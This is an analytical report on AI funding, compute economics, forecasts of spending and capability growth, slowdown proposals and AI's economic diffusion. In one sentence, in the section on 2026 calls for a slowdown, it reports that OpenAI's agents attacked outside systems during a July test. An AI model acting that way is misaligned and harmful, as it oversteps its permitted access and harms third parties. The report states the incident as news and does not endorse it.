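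OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September 2026, but GPT-6.2 had a more mixed reception. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion from investors at a $1.4 trillion valuation but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

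Annualized revenue is partly a projection. OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to an estimate of what product use would bring in over a year at its recent rate. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) argues that AI companies raise money on the growth of this figure rather than its size. That would explain why investors worry when annualized revenue stops growing, even at $50 billion.

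The loop makes it hard to tell how much of AI's progress money has caused. If researchers find a better training method that costs nothing, models improve, revenue rises and investors put in more money. Spending and capability then go up together, just as they would if the spending had caused the improvement. In the experiments behind the scaling laws, researchers chose the amount of compute themselves and measured what changed, so those experiments are better evidence that money matters than any comparison of budgets with benchmark scores.

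The claim that AI advances as long as someone funds it is hard to refute. If progress stopped, most investors would probably leave within a few years, as funders did in earlier AI winters, so nobody would see a long period of heavy spending without results.

Funding doesn't follow progress closely. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income, and lenders sometimes commit money well before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion.

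### How Anthropic's buildout attracted nearly $50 billion of debt

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces the debt behind that plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped to more than $47 billion in May. The deals are therefore a good test of whether lenders will back growth that hasn't happened yet.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company that exists only for this deal, not Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, so the loan is never much more than the value of the chips they could sell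 if something went wrong.

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It then covers whatever the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to about $29 billion.

| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
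| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders without the guarantee earn 2.75 percentage points more interest than those in A2. Part of that gap compensates them for being last in line for repayment, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most the guarantee could be worth. On A2's $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year.

The gap also suggests that lenders see a default by Anthropic as a serious possibility, but not a likely one. If the B lenders would lose everything in a default, an extra 2.75% a year would compensate them for about a 13% chance of default over five years. If they would get half their money back, it would compensate them for about a 25% chance. Lenders usually also want some reward for bearing risk, so their real estimates are probably lower.

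The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. Developers build them and rent them to Fluidstack, which rents them to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's support has limits.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which seems right for deals of this size. But Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a program for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same price, 20 GW would need about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion if it backed the same share. Its exposure at any one time would be smaller, because developers would be paying off the early leases while the later machines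 arrived. Still, a slump in demand for AI would make the guarantees less reliable, because Broadcom's chip sales would fall just when it had to pay out.

### Spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most of the money still comes from the big cloud companies. Their capital expenditure rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and is expected to reach $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. In the latest quarter, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion and Alphabet $51.4 billion, both less than analysts had expected, but Alphabet still plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

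Forecasters agree that spending growth will slow by 2028 but disagree about how much. In July, UBS expected spending to grow only 6% in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). In September, Goldman Sachs expected 12% (newmoney, *Goldman Sachs*, 2026). In November, JPMorgan predicted that spending would nearly double in 2027 and then level off (Mint, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, 2026). Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, expects spending to fall (CNR, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, 2026).

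The table includes two more forecasts for 2027, from 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The totals are not directly comparable because the forecasters count different companies.

| Forecaster | Date | Whose spending | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July 2026 | Big cloud companies | +25% | +6% |
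| Morgan Stanley | August 2026 | Cloud companies worldwide | +30%, to $1.2 trillion | +12% (reported in November) |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | Five US companies | +54%, to over $1.2 trillion | +12%, to $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine US and Chinese companies | +60%, to over $1.5 trillion | |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | All AI-related investment | nearly double, to $1.4 trillion | about level |
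| Entext | November 2026 | Big cloud companies | about +25% | |
| Capital Economics | November 2026 | AI investment | | about −10% |

Analysts have been predicting a slowdown for some time, and so far they have been badly wrong. In December 2025, the usual forecast for five big companies was that capital spending would grow 36% in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). By September, Goldman Sachs expected growth of nearly 100%. A Barron's analysis reported by Mint (2026) found that analysts had raised their initial estimates for 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the previous decade.

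A slowdown in 2028 is still more believable than the slowdowns predicted earlier, because spending is now so large. Goldman Sachs calculates that AI spending in 2027 will take a bigger share of economic output than any technology boom since the railroads of the late 19th century. Some of the growth also comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise more than 90% in 2027 but shipments to rise only about 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Part of that increase reflects newer servers doing more work, but part comes from shortages, especially of memory.

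Many forecasts of AI capabilities assume that funding will keep growing, but most of these forecasters expect it to be much closer to level from 2028. Both views could be right about 2027, but not about later years.

### What revenue would justify a trillion dollars a year

Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will invest about $1.02 trillion in AI in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). Suppose they go on spending $1 trillion every year. The revenue they would need depends mainly on how long the equipment lasts and what return investors want. The calculation below uses four assumptions:

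- Three-quarters of the money buys chips and servers that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 15. Microsoft puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived equipment.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Each gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, as Epoch AI estimates, so $1 trillion buys about 26 GW.
- Half of what customers pay for AI covers compute. The other half covers everything else, including staff, research and profit.

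An investment I that lasts n years and earns a return r has to bring in a yearly payment of

P = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

At 10%, this is 26.4 cents a year for each dollar of chips and 13.1 cents for each dollar of buildings.

| Yearly revenue needed for | One year's $1 trillion | Five years at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $198 billion | $990 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $33 billion | $165 billion |
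| Running costs | $24 billion | $120 billion |
| All compute | $255 billion | $1,275 billion |
| Total customer spending on AI | $510 billion | $2,550 billion |

Even if annual investment stays level, the revenue needed to justify it rises fivefold over the first five years, because each year's new machines must earn back their cost while the earlier ones are still running.

J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) reaches a similar answer using the bank's own cost figures. It estimates that customers would have to spend about $2.9 trillion a year in the early 2030s to cover the cost of the data centers projected for the end of 2029. It also assumes a five-year life for chips and a similar markup on compute, so the agreement is only a partial check.

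Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, and OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion. Their combined $118 billion would have to grow about 85% a year to reach $2.55 trillion in five years. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, but OpenAI hasn't grown for two months. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because other companies also sell AI, and Meta earns money from AI by selling more advertising instead of charging for the models.

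J.P. Morgan thinks customers could eventually spend $3.6 trillion a year, enough to cover the cost. That assumes about 63% of the world's knowledge workers use paid AI services, according to Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحتاج 3 تريليونات دولار سنوياً… مَن سيدفع؟*. At present, 1% of companies account for 80% of the AI spending recorded by the payments firm Ramp.

Other estimates are much lower. Goldman Sachs thinks user spending of about $1 trillion a year would give the cloud companies good returns. A year earlier, JPMorgan calculated that $650 billion a year would earn a 10% return on more than $5 trillion of investment, according to TechRider's *Una dintre cele mai importante bănci la nivel mondial atrage atenția*. The formula above gives almost the same figure if $5 trillion of equipment lasts 15 years, far longer than most people expect AI chips to stay useful.

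### Why funding might last

The best argument that funding will last is that customers are already paying to use the machines. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle grew 48% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% in 2024. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that demand for compute now exceeds supply, whereas only 7% of the fiber-optic network was in use in 2002, after the dot-com bubble. But some of this demand comes from developers who buy compute with investors' money, so the shortage would ease if that money ran out.

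Anthropic's customers are also spending more. By September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as the year before.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, the notes did too. It had to record that increase as a loss.

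Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most ever. The shares fell below the offer price before recovering to 45% above it. The company already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), nearly twice the $70 billion it had to pay on its commitments over the following year. The company looks safe for now, but its share price depends on years of continued growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that even an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

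Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also have $1.7 trillion of cloud contracts that they have yet to fulfill. These contracts are weaker evidence that the money will keep coming than their size suggests, because some of the largest customers are AI developers whose own funding is in question. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon come to $231 billion, about a seventh of the total. Some computing contracts are also easy to leave. Either side can end Anthropic's deal to rent SpaceX's Colossus data centers with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

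### Why it might not

OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, 15 times its annualized revenue. It loses far more money than Anthropic while earning less. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of cash soon. But it can't meet its compute commitments unless its revenue starts growing again or investors keep covering the shortfall.

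Any cutback in OpenAI's spending would hurt its suppliers. Oracle's stock market value jumped by more than $240 billion in one day in September 2025, mostly because of a five-year, $300 billion deal with OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s funding challenges loom over Oracle, Broadcom deal spree*. Oracle has since borrowed so heavily that S&P rates its debt one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

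The big companies' cash is also running short. Epoch AI (2026) found that cash from operations at the five biggest spenders was growing only 23% a year, while their capital spending was growing about 70%. In June it projected that the spending would exceed the cash from operations in about the third quarter, and in September Goldman Sachs noted that the companies' investment exceeded their cash from operations. Oracle was the first company to spend more than its operations brought in. On the same trends, Alphabet and Meta would do so in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

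All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company pays $100 billion for chips that last five years, it spends the cash at once but subtracts only $20 billion a year from its profits. Its profits can therefore look healthy for some time after it has spent the cash.

The companies can borrow more, but perhaps not much more. JPMorgan expects AI companies to issue $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and thinks debt markets are approaching their limits. It also expects $2.9 trillion of equity funding over five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow. That is $580 billion a year, or about 80% of what the five big companies now generate from operations. They could afford that if spending levelled off, but would struggle to if it kept growing by 70% a year.

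Investors could lose a great deal of money without all of it going to waste. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls this a "useful bubble", in which society keeps the infrastructure even if the people who paid for it do badly. His examples are railroads and the internet. AI chips would be less useful to later generations because most of them will be out of date within a few years, but the buildings and power connections would last.

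Continued high spending with much slower growth looks more likely than a collapse or several more years of doubling. Customer demand is real, but it would have to grow enormously to justify even keeping investment flat. A loss of confidence would take time to affect the supply of compute, because data centers take years to build and companies raise much of the money in advance. JPMorgan thinks investors have already paid for much of 2027's construction, so if they pulled back now, supply would suffer mainly from 2028.

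## What slower spending or deliberate restraint would do to progress

If spending on AI grows much more slowly from 2028, as most of those forecasters expect, progress should slow too. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizon and OpenAI's spending plans to estimate how much. Time horizons have since grown much faster than they forecast, but their account of why compute matters has held up better.

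### How the growth of compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, which is its training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of its methods, A. They also assume that methods improve according to the standard model of research, with experiment compute, E, as the only input. Under these assumptions, the quality of methods grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute in the long run, where λ/β is the returns to research.

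Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Writing g for growth rates,

g<sub>Y</sub> = γ(g<sub>C</sub> + g<sub>A</sub>) = γ(g<sub>C</sub> + (λ/β)g<sub>E</sub>)

If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, g, and the formula becomes

g<sub>Y</sub> = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the formula, this is possible only if γ stayed constant, though in principle it could change as models improve. With a constant γ, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of time horizons.

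The paper's estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so γ(1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold (4<sup>0.89</sup>) and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured. Because growth compounds, halving the rate means compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, and the time horizon doubles every 13.6 months. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, through better price-performance, the time horizon doubles every 28 months.

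### The evidence and the forecast

Models from the same family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them tests the formula. On a graph with logarithmic axes, their time horizons should rise with training compute in a straight line with slope γ. Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. That rose to 95% after they corrected for the largest Llama models having too little data, since Meta had trained large and small models on the same text.

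With a slope of 0.454, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute if methods stay the same. But the test covers only two families, and the line seems to flatten slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, extra compute helps less and less, and a slowdown in compute would slow progress more.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

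| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if the flattening is real | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because they require more doublings after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer, so a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

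### Progress sped up anyway

By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take only 2.6 more doublings. At the most recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that length in the autumn of 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately rose to 14 months, they would reach it around the end of 2029. The forecast of 2033 now looks much too late, although the comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from those behind the forecast.

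Faster growth in compute can't explain the difference. The formula gives a doubling time of 3.6 months only if compute grows about 14-fold a year, and no leading developer's compute has grown nearly that fast. METR is also confident that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The most obvious possible flaw in the paper's analysis is that it leaves out AI research labor. An appendix adds researchers, but only human ones, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Adding them makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

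AI researchers are different, because a developer gets more of them whenever it adds chips or finds more efficient methods. Suppose AI systems do all the research labor, so that labor grows at the rate g + g<sub>A</sub>. If α is the weight of labor relative to experiment compute, the growth of methods in the long run is

g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β)g / (1 − αλ/β)

With the paper's value of 0.67 for α, methods grow 2.6 times as fast as compute, instead of 0.95 times as fast.

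| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time without AI research labor | Doubling time if AI does all research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.8 months | 3.7 months |
| 2× | 13.6 months | 7.3 months |
| 1.4× | 28 months | 15 months |

The 3.7 months in the top row is almost exactly what METR measured, but the match is partly luck. AI does not yet do all the research labor, and an α of 0.67 may be too high. At 0.5, the figure would be 4.7 months.

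The last column also shows that AI research labor speeds up progress, but progress still depends on compute. Because the AI systems doing the research run on chips, halving the growth of compute still halves the growth of time horizons. The exception is a runaway acceleration, which happens in this formula if α multiplied by λ/β reaches 1.

AI labor also can't be the whole explanation, because time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when coding agents were still weak. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents less than such a large effect would suggest. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If labor has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, losing that much compute would reduce a team's output by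 about 15%, and losing that much headcount would reduce it by about 25%. People answer hypothetical questions like this loosely, but these answers are hard to reconcile with agents that double the pace of research.

The other doubtful assumption is that training compute and time horizons have a fixed relationship. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began using more compute on each answer. Whitfill and colleagues' compute estimates leave out the compute used on answers. The change to reasoning models fits the timing of the 2024 acceleration better than AI labor does. Part of the acceleration may therefore have come from a new opportunity that gets used up, which would leave later progress more dependent on compute.

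If a temporary surge in training compute had caused the acceleration, the original formula would still hold. Todd raised that possibility for Mythos in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but METR's later finding counts against it as an explanation for the whole acceleration.

Measurement error is a less likely explanation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human timings could raise or lower the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

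Compute growth has not slowed much yet, so none of this tests the claim that slower compute growth would slow progress. The failed prediction was that steady compute growth would keep producing the same steady progress.

### Slower growth, level spending and a sharp cut

The long-run formula doesn't show how a slowdown would unfold, because methods take time to adjust. The table below follows a developer for five years after its funding changes. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier example of a level research budget, where compute and methods had both been tripling every year. AI is assumed to do none of the research.

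| Spending from now on | Compute after 5 years | Methods | Time horizon | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 243× | 243× | 147× | 5 years |
| Growth slows to 24% a year | 16× | 30× | 16× | 2.8 years |
| Level | 5.4× | 15× | 7.4× | 2.0 years |
| Falls by three-quarters, then stays level | 1.3× | 4.6× | 2.3× | 0.8 years |

**Slower growth** means that compute grows 24% a year, half its previous rate. Developers still train larger models and run more experiments every year, but they make less progress in five years than they used to make in three. Most of the bank forecasts for 2028 fall between this row and the next, though the leading developers could do better for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

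If spending stays level, progress slows gradually but doesn't stop. The time horizon still grows more than sevenfold in five years, while its doubling time lengthens towards the long-run figure of 28 months, or perhaps 15 months if AI does the research.

A developer that loses three-quarters of its budget can't, for a little over two years, train a model better than its existing one. After that, progress resumes at roughly the pace that a constant budget of the smaller size would allow. Existing models don't get worse in the meantime. Businesses can keep adopting them, engineers can build better software around them, and smaller developers can copy their abilities through distillation.

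A crash in investment would probably reduce compute less than spending. Data centers are cheap to run once they are built, so their owners, or whoever bought them out of bankruptcy, would keep renting out the chips at almost any price that covered running costs. If rental prices halved, a developer with a quarter of its old budget could still afford half its old compute, and it could train a better model after about ten months instead of more than two years. The loss of skilled people would be harder to reverse. Research groups broke up in earlier AI winters, and the formula doesn't account for losing people who know how to run a large training job.

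The figures in all four rows would be higher if they accounted for research done by AI. How much higher is uncertain, but the order would stay the same, because a developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

### Slowing down on purpose

A developer can also slow progress without spending less, by moving compute from capability research to something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written several models of this choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute among customers, safety research and capability research, and sets the pace of progress as

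pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

In this model, the pace of AI progress is proportional to the square root of the compute a developer puts into capability research. Halving the share of compute that goes to this research therefore slows progress to 1/√2, or 71%, of its previous pace. The pace also rises with capability, because better models speed up research. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve.

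The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In its scenario, a developer that puts half its compute into capability research takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. These figures, including a tenfold rise in φ, are based largely on the AI Futures Project's judgment rather than on measurements.

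If the developer halves that share to 25%, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that the period lasts 22.1 months. Working at 71% of the pace would suggest about 25 months, but compute keeps growing, so the developer does the later work with more of it. For a research share of x percent, the number of months is

T = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.83√(50/x))

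The square-root relationship affects the result less than one might expect. If the pace rose in direct proportion to research compute, and the period still lasted 18 months at full speed, halving the share would stretch it to 23.4 months.

The same approach makes it possible to compare restraint with slower funding.

| Choice | Share for capability research | Growth of compute per year | Months to finish |
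|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 4× | 18 |
| Halve the research share | 25% | 4× | 22 |
| Pause for a year at the start, then full speed | 0%, then 50% | 4× | 23 |
| Level budget, cheaper chips | 50% | 1.4× | 26 |
| No growth in compute | 50% | none | 32 |
| Reserve 95% for customers and safety | 5% | 4× | 33 |

A level budget causes a longer delay than halving the research share or pausing for a year. The one-year pause delays progress by only about five months because the developer has four times as much compute when it resumes. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a developer that wanted to keep the full twelve-month delay could repeat its original schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. A pause therefore delays progress much more if a limit on research compute follows it.

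These models make the questionable assumption that compute grows whatever the developer does. Investors pay for new data centers partly because they expect better AI, and a long pause could make them stop, which would make the delay longer than the table suggests. But a developer with more customers than it can serve could immediately use the chips freed by a pause to serve them, so a short pause might hardly affect its income.

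The last row comes from one of four options the AI Futures Project has proposed for pacing AI development. Under this option, developers would reserve at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. The other options are a temporary pause, a rule that developers use only models at least nine months old for their own research, and a cap on each company's monthly risk of catastrophe. A safety requirement alone would not necessarily slow capability research, because a developer could take the compute from its customers instead.

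### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

Each developer gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's model of three competing companies, this makes racing rational even when all of them would be better off going slower. Racing companies finish in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend that to 69 months. By the formula above, the longer timeline means using less than 0.1% of compute for capability research, which is close to a halt.

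The 69-month figure depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so it isn't much use as a target. The more useful result is that when one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no speed limit, and it doesn't slow the race in the model.

Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country that pauses while a rival six months behind keeps going. The rival needs about twelve months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

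If both countries pause, each must be able to detect cheating by the other in time to respond. If the pause limits research but lets chip purchases continue, both countries' compute keeps growing, so a secret program could catch up faster the longer the agreement lasts. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to less than six after two years of the pause, and the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months. These figures are illustrative, but the problem is serious for any pause of this kind.

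### The call for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies began to discuss restraint openly in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

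On September 12, days after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, Amodei wrote in an essay that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and added that progress would still seem fast. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* describes the three steps he proposed. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into the effort.

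Amodei ranked possible agreements between rival governments by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next came testing models before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and finally a general slowdown or pause. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

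Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with the proposal within hours. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports a wider range of views. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control the oversight. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He said companies already had good reasons to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed one of its own products without asking rivals to do the same. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought the proposal was far too weak and called for an indefinite international moratorium. President Trump dismissed the concerns, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the proposal.

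After its agents attacked outside systems during a test in July, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. This is a small example of a well-funded developer choosing slower progress for reasons other than a lack of money. OpenAI still released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November.

Anthropic has shown little public sign of slowing down so far. METR was examining the company when Amodei published his essay, and found its models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* contrasts this pace with the calls for a slowdown. Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, so the acceleration does not make him a hypocrite, but Gan's model of competing companies would predict it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and an analyst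 quoted by TheWrap thought the essay would reinforce the reputation for safety that investors were paying for.

A coordinated slowdown would also need a way to measure speed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed using its pretraining results as a pacing measure when it published them in November. But a limit on pretraining alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

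## Growth, jobs and science if capabilities keep advancing

Whatever pace developers choose, a better model changes the economy only when people use it and reorganize their work around it. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion", and it has usually been slow. In the 1890s, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own small motor.

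### Why the effects lag behind the models

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electrification as a guide to what AI will do. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Better models directly speed up only the first stage.

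The later stages also have limits. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the cost of not modernizing it is enormous. A product's design can also limit how much people use a model's abilities. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for nearly a year, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

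Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a new benchmark record is not evidence against their view. But they also made a prediction about capabilities, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A separate match between ten professional forecasters and ten programs ended in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so the prediction has narrowly held so far.

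AI models can become more capable without helping people produce better work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, comparing people working alone, people using one of 13 models, and the models by themselves. On self-contained tasks graded from 0 to 7, people without AI averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, although the strongest models scored more than 6 on their own. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse. Better models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress. On tasks that required several steps and outside actions, the saving was too small to distinguish from chance, but the models had no access to tools.

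An employer could avoid the loss of quality by letting the model do the task alone. The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did is that a system that takes over a whole job requires less retraining and reorganization than a tool does. But employers have to trust the system first, and agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. Even if AI can do most of a job, someone still has to do the rest and answer for the result.

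### Acemoglu's task arithmetic

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, treats AI as a saving on a fixed list of tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies four numbers:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating within ten years × saving in labor costs × labor's share of all costs

With his figures, this is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.7% over a decade. Companies also invest more when productivity rises, but even with that investment, AI would add less than 2% to GDP over the decade.

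Future capability hardly enters the calculation. The 27% comes from experiments in which call-center workers and writers used early models, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, questioned some of these inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points every year, about ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

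*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reruns the formula assuming that models keep improving at the same rate, and gets about 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's figure. The increase depends almost as much on an assumption about adoption as on the one about capability. Replacing the 27% with 175%, the average gain in what a worker produces per minute with those improved models, multiplies the estimate by 6.5. Dropping the 23% multiplies it by another 4.3, on the assumption that AI is so cheap that companies will use it for every exposed task.

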